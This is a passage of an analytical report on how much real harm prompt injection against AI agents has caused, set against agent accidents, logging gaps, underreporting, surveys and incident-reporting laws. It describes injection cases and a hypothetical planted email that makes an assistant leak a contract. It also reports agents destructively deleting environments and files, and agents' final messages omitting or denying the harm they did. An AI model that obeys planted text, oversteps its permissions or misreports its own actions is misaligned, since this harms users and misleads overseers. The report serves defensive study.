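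Fixes to products probably help more than the success rates suggest, because the rebuilt products lack the vendors' repairs. When Wang and colleagues added defences from the incident reports or the vendors' repairs, harm fell to between 1% and 7% of sessions. Some of those defences were narrow. When the team rewrote some of the attacks to avoid checks on the agent's tools, such as lists of blocked addresses, DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 30 of 69 sessions, compared with 5 of 144 before the rewriting.

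Fixes and better models are a good explanation for why last year's published attacks do little damage now, but they don't explain why so few people seem to have suffered from those attacks while they still worked. EchoLeak worked for months before Microsoft repaired Copilot, and Cline's bug-sorting agent was open to strangers for seven weeks.

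## Deciding what caused the damage

Some damage from prompt injection may be recorded under another cause. An investigator usually starts with the damage, such as a leaked file, and has to trace it back to the action that caused it, then to the reason for that action. Both steps depend on logs that may not exist, and news reports often name a cause before anyone has examined the logs.

### Why an injection is hard to recognise

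The planted text may be gone by the time anyone investigates. In the Cline and Grok cases, the attacker changed or deleted it. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) consulted 23 experts on what to record when someone attacks an agent. Their paper, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, warns that manipulated text may exist in the agent's context only before or during the task, and recommends storing the whole context in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. If the agent saved the instruction in its memory, it may have read the planted text weeks before the harm.

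Many logs show that an agent was used but not what it read. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of Copilot's prompts and answers out of its main audit log, for privacy and security. Investigators have to get the text through a separate tool for legal searches. The log may also be missing entries. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*, a flaw that Microsoft fixed in August 2025 reportedly let users open and summarise files through Copilot without leaving an entry in the audit log.

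Companies also delete logs after a while. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing. The logs that the European Union's AI Act requires must be kept for at least six months, but the Act does not specify that they cover tool calls or changes to an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues also point out that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly.

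An assistant normally works with its user's valid credentials, so a mail server may be unable to distinguish a message the user sent from one the assistant sent on a stranger's instructions.

Finally, injection may be only the first step of an intrusion. The official advisory on the Cline release names a compromised token as the cause. This is accurate, but anyone counting incidents from such advisories would record a stolen credential and no injection.

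### What checking the reports changed

Wang and colleagues had language models compare each of the 253 incidents they collected with the most detailed source available, such as a company's post-mortem or the victim's own account. The check confirmed 168 incidents as recorded and corrected 76. Another 2 conflicted with their sources, and 7 remained unconfirmed.

Most of the corrections concerned a number, a date or the name of a model, so the 76 are not a count of wrongly identified causes. "Confirmed" also does not mean that the cause is certain, because the check can catch a headline that distorts a post-mortem but not a mistake in the post-mortem itself.

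One of the two contradicted reports appeared in October 2026, when the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the production company Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server" and that the agent had deleted the edited second series of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Foreign outlets repeated the claim, including Tom's Hardware in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, although Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) already described it as disputed.

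The broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion and that no AI was involved. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reports that a backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the show needed a new edit, and TV4 moved the premiere from November to 2027. Priestley does not describe the evidence behind TV4's finding, but TV4 had little to gain from blaming a person, which is almost as embarrassing as blaming an agent. The incident therefore doesn't belong in a count of damage by agents.

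### The outage linked to Kiro

The cause of a 13-hour outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025 is harder to settle. According to GeekWire's summary of the dispute, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and that Kiro had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

In a published rebuttal, Amazon attributed the outage to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

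These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon explains why the deletion was possible and the newspaper's sources describe who chose it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes Amazon as calling it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", so Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved. Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem with the same role. That is probably true, but an engineer asked to make the same changes might not have deleted the environment.

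Both sides' evidence is limited. Amazon sells Kiro and has an interest in defending it, while the newspaper's sources are anonymous. Amazon has not published a log of the session, which would show what the engineer asked for, what Kiro proposed and whether anyone approved it.

The parties also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that this outage affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson told GeekWire that it happened elsewhere in Amazon. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed another Financial Times report that internal Amazon documents described a "trend of incidents" involving "Gen-AI assisted changes" along with other factors. This report makes it more believable that AI tools have contributed to outages at Amazon, but it is not evidence about what happened in December.

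Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Kiro incident as an experiment, and none of the models they tried deleted the environment. This is only weak evidence in Amazon's favour, because the public reports don't include the conversation and tool output that led to the deletion, and the team had to guess them.

Later retellings can make a disputed cause look settled, and someone compiling a catalogue from them could easily miss the dispute. Chandrasekharan (2026), in *5 AI Security Incidents That Broke Things in Production*, presents Kiro's decision as fact and adds that Kiro acted before any human could intervene. The article mentions Amazon's position, but mainly to criticise the company for shifting responsibility.

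### The agent's own account

An agent's own account of what happened is not a reliable substitute for a log. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions (57%), and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49 (37%).

An investigator who relied on the agent's final message would have missed the harm in more than half of the Gemini sessions. The agent was not necessarily hiding anything in these sessions. An agent that deletes a user's files after copying only empty placeholders may report success because nothing it has read shows the loss.

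The reasoning a model writes before it acts is more useful than an explanation it gives afterwards. That reasoning may contain a false assumption or mention a planted instruction. But Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect what produced the action.

Even complete records may not reveal a single cause. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned each to the point just before the first harmful step and let the same model choose again. They then repeated this with one change at a time, such as adding a warning or removing an attacker's text. They treated a change as revealing a cause if it reduced the harm by at least half and adding a neutral note did not.

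At least one cause was found in 118 of the sessions (57%), and 62 of those had more than one. The attacker's text was a cause in 13 sessions. In another 14, the harmful step seemed to be a rare slip that the same model usually did not repeat. Investigators of real incidents seldom have a complete record of the session, let alone the chance to run it again.

### Doubts about whether the agent acted

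An investigator has to establish that an agent did something before asking why. Kumar and colleagues mark the AI's role as debatable in 113 of AIR's 487 records, almost a quarter. In such cases, it may be unclear whether the agent acted, was only the target of an attack, or gave an answer that a person then acted on.

They tested how much this uncertainty matters. Of the 380 records where they judged that an agent had acted, counting driverless vehicles as agents, 124 (33%) involved realized harm. Without the debatable records, the share is 100 of 315 (32%). Depending on how the debatable records are classified, the share could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

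This range is for how many of the recorded agent actions did real harm, not how many were injections. It doesn't include the further uncertainty about why an agent acted. The registry also doesn't say which tools the agent could use in any of its 487 records, because the public sources don't establish this well enough.

### A hypothetical case: a forwarded contract

Suppose a company's mail server shows that an employee's account sent a confidential contract to an outside address. She uses an assistant that can read and send her mail, and she says she didn't send the contract. There are at least four possible explanations:

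- **Injection:** an email in her inbox contained an instruction to forward the contract, and the assistant obeyed it.
- **Model error:** she asked the assistant to send the contract to a colleague, and it picked an outside contact with the same name.
- **User instruction:** she asked the assistant to send it to that address, and has forgotten or doesn't want to admit it.
- **Account theft:** someone with her stolen login sent it, either directly or through the assistant.

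The mail server's entry could look the same in all four cases. The table below shows what would distinguish them, based on the kinds of records that Pustozerova and colleagues and Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping.

| Record | Injection | Model error | User instruction | Account theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins, devices and access tokens | Her normal session | Her normal session | Her normal session | Probably an unfamiliar session or device |
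| Requests to the assistant | Something else, such as a summary of her inbox | Send the contract to a colleague | Send the contract to this address | None, or a request from the thief |
| Everything the model read, including its memory | An outsider's instruction to send the contract | Two contacts with the same name | No outsider's instruction | No outsider's instruction |
| Tool calls and their inputs | The assistant finds and sends the contract | The assistant sends it to the wrong contact | The assistant sends it as requested | No call if the thief used the mailbox directly |
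| First appearance of the outside address | The outsider's text | The address book | Her request | The thief's request or message |

Login records can reveal a theft, and the employee's requests to the assistant can show whether she asked for the message. But if the company has not kept what the model read, it may not be able to tell an injection from a model error, because in both cases the assistant did something she had not asked for. If her requests are missing too, the normal login makes her the obvious suspect, and the company might record the leak as her mistake.

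A planted instruction in her inbox would not prove an injection either, because agents often read such text without obeying it, as they did in nearly all of Wang and colleagues' rebuilds of published exploits. So the investigator should check whether the instruction names the same file and address as the message, and whether the assistant read the instruction before sending it.

A stronger test is to rerun the task several times, both with the planted text and with neutral text in its place. If the agent sends out the contract only when the planted text is present, injection is the likely cause. The test requires the saved context and the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

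Some cases would remain debatable even with perfect records. Suppose the employee had told the assistant to answer her mail and send people the documents they asked for, and a stranger posing as a client had politely requested the contract. The assistant would have followed both her instruction and the stranger's request by sending it. Investigators might disagree about whether this was prompt injection or ordinary fraud made possible by a careless instruction.

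Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of events rather than choosing a single cause. In their analysis of EchoLeak, the chain includes the malicious email, Copilot's failure to filter it and the model's response. They note that public information does not show whether the model mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway.

### How mistakes change the count

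Mistakes can also make injection look more common than it is. An employee who leaked a file might blame the assistant, and a company might prefer to blame a clever attacker rather than its own loose permissions. A journalist may also report a demonstration as if it had harmed someone.

Injections are a small share of recorded incidents, so even if investigators rarely blame injection by mistake, false cases can make up much of the total. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 1,000 incidents are injections. If investigators miss half of them, they count 15. If they also blame injection for 2% of the other 970, they add about 19 false cases. The published total of 34 would be close to the true 30, but most of the cases in it would be wrong.

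Hidden injections are unlikely to explain much of the harm in the ROGUE-AI catalogue that is now attributed to accidents. The most common harm is lost data, and most attackers gain little by deleting a stranger's files. In the best-known cases, the owner also knew what the agent had been working on. Unrecognized injections are more likely to be among leaks and thefts that nobody has connected with an agent, which an incident catalogue would therefore leave out.

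## What goes unreported: surveys, incentives and reporting duties

An organisation that knows what an agent did to it may still tell nobody. Surveys suggest that most incidents stay private, and the new AI safety laws will reveal few of them because their reporting thresholds are far above a typical loss. But underreporting can explain the shortage of recorded prompt injections only if organisations are much less likely to report injections than accidents.

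### OWASP's ranking of prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, put prompt injection first in its August 2026 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, as it had in both earlier versions. It acknowledged that injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clear cases reach public databases and "the public count understates the risk".

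OWASP's ranking combines incident data with a vote by hundreds of practitioners on which risks matter most. According to ReversingLabs, OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and its classifiers sorted the 6,639 that had enough detail. The vote counts for three quarters of the final ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because OWASP did not want one noisy year of data to override the practitioners. A risk can therefore rank first with few recorded incidents if practitioners rate it highly enough.

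Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, treats the low count as a sign that defences are working, which OWASP calls the "defense effect". The effect may well be real, since OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail. But an attack that a defence stops harms nobody, so no damage is missing from the record. If the defence effect explains the low count, the count is roughly right about actual harm and understates only the harm that would occur if companies stopped defending themselves.

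OWASP's explanation is also hard to test, because the count would be just as low if attackers rarely tried or victims rarely noticed. Steve Wilson, who founded the project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If he is right, the defences that work must be mostly outside the model, such as restricted permissions, and organisations without them should be suffering more injections. No such group of victims has been publicly reported, but organisations that neglect permissions probably neglect their logs too, so they may not notice injections.

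The incident data don't measure harm, because a vulnerability database lists software flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Injections make up most of the attacks researchers have demonstrated on agent products, so OWASP's data may contain many that are hard to see because the categories overlap. "Excessive agency" covers damage a model does because it has too many tools, permissions or freedoms, including when someone has manipulated it. A planted email that makes an assistant delete files could go under that heading, and one that makes it leak a contract could go under "sensitive information disclosure". OWASP's low count of injections is therefore weak support for the ROGUE-AI catalogue's count of two harmful ones.

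The data agree better with the catalogues on agents' own mistakes. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the incident record. Invicti explains that the category now includes wrong answers that lead an agent to take a wrong action. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, with the vote and the incident data in agreement. However, these categories are broad, and much misinformation involves no agent.

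The people behind the list have some interest in its result. OWASP (2026) names several security companies among the project's sponsors, and Wilson is an executive at the security vendor Exabeam. Practitioners who work on injection may also rank it highly because they know it best. They may be right that injection deserves the most work, but their vote is not an estimate of how much damage it has done.

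### What organisations report anonymously

Surveys remove some of the reasons to keep quiet about incidents, because respondents do not have to name their employer in public. In four surveys published in 2026, roughly half to two thirds of respondents reported an incident. Companies that sell security products ran or commissioned all four surveys.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran a survey for Token Security, and The Paypers describes the sample. Zenity sponsored another Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey and helped write the questionnaire, according to Claw Times. Check Point's results come from IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’*, and Proofpoint's come from a summary by State of AI.

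| Company behind the survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, January 2026 | "AI agent-related incidents" in the past 12 months | 65% |
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| Check Point | 1,042 cybersecurity and IT professionals | An "AI-related security incident" | 54% |
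| Proofpoint | More than 1,400 security professionals in 12 countries, January 2026 | A "confirmed or suspected" AI-related incident | 50% of organisations with AI security controls |

An "incident" in these surveys need not involve harm. IT Brew points out that the term could cover anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot. Proofpoint's figure includes suspected incidents. Zenity's survey also reports that 53% of organisations had agents exceed their intended permissions, which may not have hurt anyone. The 18-percentage-point gap between the two Cloud Security Alliance surveys is too large to be chance in samples of this size, so the wording, the dates or the choice of respondents must have affected the results considerably.

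The survey for Token Security is the most useful because it also covers consequences. Of the organisations with incidents, 61% reported data exposure, 43% operational disruption and 35% financial losses. If each of the 418 respondents spoke for a different organisation, about 270 organisations had an incident and about 95 of those lost money. Wang and colleagues found only 72 harmful incidents worldwide in almost two years. The public catalogues must be missing most incidents, because even if nine in ten of the reported financial losses were trivial or unrelated to agents, nine or ten would remain, and the respondents represent a tiny fraction of the organisations that use agents.

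The 65% figure cannot be assumed to hold for all companies, because people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a questionnaire about them. In the same survey, 82% of organisations had agents running that they had not known about, so some respondents were probably guessing about what their agents had done.

These headline figures are good evidence that organisations keep incidents quiet, but they don't show what kind of incidents, because none of them separates attacks from accidents. Many of the incidents respondents had in mind may have been something other than injection, such as an employee pasting confidential data into a chatbot.

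### Who keeps quiet and who speaks up

A company that admits it lost customers' data may drive those customers away, and the admission can become evidence in a lawsuit. Its contracts may also forbid it to discuss a supplier's product or a client's records. The security firm it hires to investigate usually works under a confidentiality agreement, so the people who understand the incident best can't describe it publicly. Small losses stay private because writing them up takes longer than repairing them.

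Victims of accidents have more reason to go public than victims of theft. Jer Crane of PocketOS did so before he knew whether Railway could recover his data, and publicity may press a hosting company to try harder. A company whose documents were stolen has little to gain from a public post, because publicity cannot undo the theft. The company may also have to explain why its software followed instructions in a stranger's email.

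AI companies have mixed motives for disclosing incidents. They learn a lot from their own records and sometimes publish what they learn, but each disclosure invites questions from customers and regulators. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of not disclosing most of its incidents. Companies can also report an incident late because they didn't notice it sooner. Fortune reported that Philadelphia's police called it "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent them.

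Researchers, by contrast, gain from publishing. A demonstrated attack on a well-known product can earn them a bug bounty, a conference talk or a job, and it embarrasses the vendor rather than the researcher. This helps explain why harmless demonstrations make up so much of Kumar and colleagues' registry.

Security vendors have an even stronger interest in finding a real victim. A named customer who lost money to a planted email would help sales far more than another demonstration. Vendors also examine customers' systems after attacks, and they can publish cases without names, as Glow Labs did with the leaked screenshots. So far, they have described planted pages, tools for sale and alleged frauds, but very few injections with evidence of a loss. This is a reason to doubt that investigators know of many injections, but it is weaker evidence about injections that nobody has recognised.

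### What the law requires

The American laws on powerful AI models apply to the companies that develop them, not to a business that loses data while using one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or following the theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). They also include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

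New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach but has a shorter reporting deadline. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Auditors might find incidents that a developer failed to report, but they will examine the developer, not its customers.

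The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU has moved to postpone most of its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, so the reporting duty for those systems may have little effect before then.

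Two other kinds of law cover smaller losses. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The Act governs products rather than how a company deploys an agent (Constantin, 2026, *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*). Data protection law applies to whoever holds personal data, whatever software was involved.

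| Law | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Death or injury, catastrophic harm, or certain deception by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | Probably summaries only |
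| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for deaths and infrastructure | No automatic publication |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | No automatic publication |
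| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | The organisation responsible for the data | Loss, destruction, alteration or disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours | No automatic publication, but the people affected must hear if the risk is high |
| California's data-breach law | Businesses that hold residents' data | An unauthorised person obtains certain kinds of unencrypted personal data | 30 days to tell the people affected | The attorney general publishes notices sent to more than 500 residents |

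### Two ordinary losses under these laws

Suppose a coding agent deletes one company's customer database by mistake. Nobody is injured and the damage is far below $1 billion, so the state laws on frontier models do not apply. A coding agent is not normally a high-risk system under the AI Act. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require a report because no attacker exploited anything, and California's breach law does not cover the loss because nobody obtained the data. The GDPR probably does apply if the records concern people in Europe, since its definition of a breach includes accidental loss. The company would then have to tell the regulator, which would not have to tell the public.

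If a planted email made an assistant send the same database to a thief, the laws on frontier models still would not apply. The GDPR would, and so would California's breach law if the records included something like names with social security numbers. The assistant's maker might have to report an exploited vulnerability in Europe, but only if it found out and the weakness was in the product. If a customer had simply given the assistant too many permissions, the maker might have no vulnerability to report.

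A private company may have no duty under any of these laws to tell anyone about the theft of a price list, a contract draft or source code, if the stolen material contains no personal data. Office assistants and coding agents handle this sort of material all day. The laws would therefore miss many thefts by prompt injection even if every company obeyed them and recognised every attack.

Where breach laws do apply, they are more likely to bring thefts to light than accidents, particularly in the United States. A company may have to give public notice if its customer list is stolen, but usually not if the list is deleted. Kumar and colleagues mention a related problem in a public database of security breaches, whose maintainers warn that legal requirements skew its contents. A notice may also leave out the cause. A customer told that "an unauthorised party" obtained her details cannot tell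 whether it used a stolen password or prompt injection. The Spanish breach that Townsend describes is unusual because the regulator itself announced that an AI agent was involved.

The thresholds can exclude even well-known cases. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took private data and forced the company to rebuild machines, but no one has reported any death or injury. Whether SB 53 required a report would depend on the clause about deceiving the developer, and lawyers could disagree about whether it applies.

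### What voluntary reports can measure

Aviation has faced the same reluctance to report. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and other staff have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System instead of to the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to its database. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

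Kumar and colleagues take the system as a precedent for their own registry. NASA merges reports of the same event into one incident, but states that its reports still cannot be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. If reports of a mistake double, pilots may be making it twice as often, or a safety campaign may have encouraged more of them to report it.

Such reports can still show that a problem exists and how it happens. If they are accurate, they also give a minimum count of events. A similar system for agents would be useful for hazards like the iCloud placeholders that led both Codex and Claude Code to destroy files in the ROGUE-AI experiments. A vendor could fix that problem with a handful of detailed reports, even if nobody knew how many users had lost files.

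Aviation can also calculate accident rates, but only because operators must report accidents, official investigators look for the cause, and authorities know roughly how many flights take off. No one collects all of this information for the everyday losses that agents cause.

Immunity from punishment would make people less afraid to report incidents, but it wouldn't help them discover incidents they hadn't noticed. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude will often find out, because the instruments show it and a controller may call. Someone whose assistant has sent a file to a stranger gets no such warning. A voluntary reporting system for agents would therefore probably collect many more accidents than prompt injections at first, which might widen the imbalance in the public record even if injections were common.

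### Does silence hide injections more than accidents?

Silence changes the ratio of accidents to injections only if it affects them unequally. The ROGUE-AI catalogue has 62 harmful accidents and 2 injections, a ratio of 31 to 1. The true ratio depends on how likely each kind is to become public:

accidents ÷ injections = 31 × (share of injections that become public ÷ share of accidents that become public)

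If one in ten accidents and one in ten injections become public, there were 620 accidents and 20 injections, and the ratio of accidents to injections is still 31. If only one injection in a hundred becomes public, there were 200 injections to the same 620 accidents. For injections to be as common as those 620 accidents, only one in 310 could have become public. These reporting rates are hypothetical, and the ratio itself could easily change, because one more confirmed injection would lower it to about 21.

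Judging by the GitHub complaints about lost data, the catalogue probably contains no more than 19% of data-loss accidents. If the same were true of accidents in general, there would have been at least 330 of them. If there had been as many prompt injections, the two in the catalogue would be at most 0.6% of the total.

There are good reasons to think injections become public less often. Data theft is harder to notice than deletion, and an injection is harder to trace. Victims of theft have less to gain from publicity than people who want their data back. Spies choose targets that rarely discuss security failures, and they have no reason to reveal themselves by demanding money.

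Some pressures make injections more likely to be reported than accidents. Breach laws expose thefts more readily than deletions, and researchers and vendors are looking for a real injection to publish. Companies also have reasons to hide accidents, since only they and their supplier can be blamed for a deletion that involved no attacker. Thefts with stolen passwords are as hard to notice as injections, yet investigators find many of them. This is some evidence that they would find injections too, but they have decades of practice with login records and no equally good records for injections.

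The kind of damage affects whether harm is reported more than these general pressures do. An injected payment or deletion is about as noticeable as an accidental one. The two best-documented injections both had visible results, with money missing from Grok's wallet and an unauthorised release of Cline. Of the 76 researcher demonstrations of injection in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 27 (36%) made unauthorised changes to a system. If real attacks had the same mix, only such changes were visible, and those changes became public as often as accidents do, the two known cases would correspond to between five and six injections in all, compared with 62 accidents.

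Real attackers may prefer quiet theft more strongly than researchers do, which would make the number of hidden injections larger. Under the same assumptions, injections would be as numerous as accidents only if about 3% of them left a visible change. That share is implausibly low for ordinary criminals, because many of them want money, and payments, extortion and sales of stolen data tend to attract attention eventually. It is quite possible for espionage. Under-reporting could therefore hide many document thefts by injection, but it is unlikely to hide large numbers of emptied accounts and deleted databases.

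## How the scale of use changes what a small count means

The public record suggests that accidents with agents outnumber harmful injections, but it doesn't show how likely either is in an ordinary session. Estimating that requires a total to divide the counts by, such as the number of sessions, actions or attempted attacks. Two harmful injections in a thousand sessions would be alarming, but two in a billion would be a tiny risk if the record were complete. Developers publish some figures on how much people use agents, but not enough to calculate a rate.

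### A comparison with self-driving cars

Reported incidents can increase because each use becomes more dangerous, people use the technology more, or journalists pay more attention to it. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well a public incident count works without a measure of how much people use the technology. They chose self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year.

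From January 2019 to February 2025, the AI Incident Database listed at most 4 self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The two series had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, although companies reported collisions in nearly all of those months. Such small monthly numbers make some mismatch unavoidable, but someone with only the database would have learned little about when collisions were frequent.

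Mileage is also needed to see how the incident rate changes over time. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat, while the number per million miles drifted downwards. Abraham and colleagues take this as a sign that growth in driving, not worse safety, accounts for the incidents. However, the decline is too uncertain to rule out chance.

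### How much people use agents

Nobody publishes a total for how much agents are used, so the closest available measure is the number of users. OpenAI has released the most figures. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Codex had more than 1.6 million weekly users, over three times as many as a month earlier. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) put the number at more than 5 million by 2 June. About 20% of them were knowledge workers, a group OpenAI counts separately from developers. *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍* (鲍), a report on a Chinese financial news site, gives a combined 10 million users on 21 July for Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for general office tasks. That is about 1% of the more than 900 million people who use ChatGPT every week, so the number of agent users could still grow much larger.

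Agent activity has grown faster than the number of users. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that more than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week. It also found a nearly tenfold rise, over about half a year, in the share of individual users who had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours. Most of the team work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, and Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* that every figure comes from the company itself.

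The best source on the actions themselves is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build agents on its models, and had Claude classify them. Nearly half were for software engineering. Claude judged that 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, that 73% had a person involved in some way, and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions.

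At that rate, a million tool calls include about 8,000 actions that nobody can undo. Most of these are presumably what the user wanted, such as an email to a customer. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the text around a single call, which is hard even for the people involved. For more than a day, Crane did not know whether PocketOS had lost its data for good.

The 73% is an upper bound, because Anthropic's staff found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. People also supervise complex work less closely: they were involved in 67% of the calls for complex tasks, compared with 87% for the simplest ones. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with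 5% for new users, so many of them were still watching.

Anthropic collected these approval figures between late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode became Claude Code's default for terminal sessions, so people probably approve a smaller share of actions now.

Anthropic gives the size of its sample but not the total number of tool calls. It has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions, and it can't always tell real work from a test. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security evaluations. The most useful denominator for prompt injection would be the number of emails, web pages and bug reports by strangers that agents read, or the number of those that contained a payload, but no developer appears to publish either figure for its agents.

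### The expected number of public cases

The steps from a planted text to a public report can be written as a product:

expected public cases = *N* × *e* × *c* × *h* × *d* × *a* × *r*

*N* is the number of agent sessions, and *e* is the chance that the agent encounters a payload in a session. The other letters are the chances that the agent complies (*c*), that this causes harm (*h*), that someone detects the harm (*d*), that an investigator attributes it correctly (*a*), and that someone publishes a report (*r*). Each chance assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

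The table applies the formula to two sets of invented values. Each cell gives the chance for one step and the number of cases left after it.

| Step | If harm is rare | If harm is frequent but hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions (*N*) | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| The agent meets a payload (*e*) | 1 in 100,000, leaving 10,000 | 1 in 10,000, leaving 100,000 |
| The agent complies (*c*) | 1%, leaving 100 | 10%, leaving 10,000 |
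| Somebody suffers harm (*h*) | 5%, leaving 5 | 20%, leaving 2,000 |
| Someone detects the harm (*d*) | 80%, leaving 4 | 10%, leaving 200 |
| Someone attributes it correctly (*a*) | 75%, leaving 3 | 10%, leaving 20 |
| Someone publishes it (*r*) | 67%, leaving 2 | 10%, leaving 2 |

Both columns end with two public cases, but the second has 400 times as many victims. The second column doesn't require an extreme assumption about secrecy. If a case has to pass three steps to become public, with a 10% chance of passing each, 999 of every 1,000 cases stay hidden. Chances that low are plausible only for harm that is hard to notice, such as copied documents.

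The steps affect one another, so averages from separate studies are poor substitutes for the invented values. An attacker who words an email carefully makes the agent more likely to comply and the victim less likely to notice. Multiplying the compliance rate for crude text on web pages by the detection rate for deleted databases would give a result for a kind of attack that hardly exists.

### An estimate for ordinary web pages

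Researchers have measured how common injections are on web pages and how often models obey them. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari and colleagues found injections on 9,676 pages among 1.2 billion addresses, or about 8 per million. At that rate, agents reading a billion randomly chosen pages would encounter about 8,000 with an injection. If they obeyed 1% of these, they would follow about 80 planted instructions.

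The 1% is a round number within the measured range. Across all four page formats, closed-source models such as GPT followed 0.6% of the injections and small models followed 4.2%. At those rates, models would follow about 50 and 340 instructions, respectively.

Nearly all of the 80 followed instructions would be harmless, because only about 1% of the injections in the whole collection were attempts to steal information or run destructive commands. If models obeyed these as readily as the rest, about one of the 80 would be dangerous, and the agent would still need the right permissions to carry it out.

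However, a billion pages may not be many. If 10 million people each had agents that read 100 pages a week (an invented figure), the agents would read a billion pages a week. In a year they would follow around 4,000 planted instructions, of which perhaps 45 would be dangerous. Much of the dangerous text is crude and many agents can't carry out its instructions, so the estimate is compatible with a few real victims a year from ordinary web pages, or with none.

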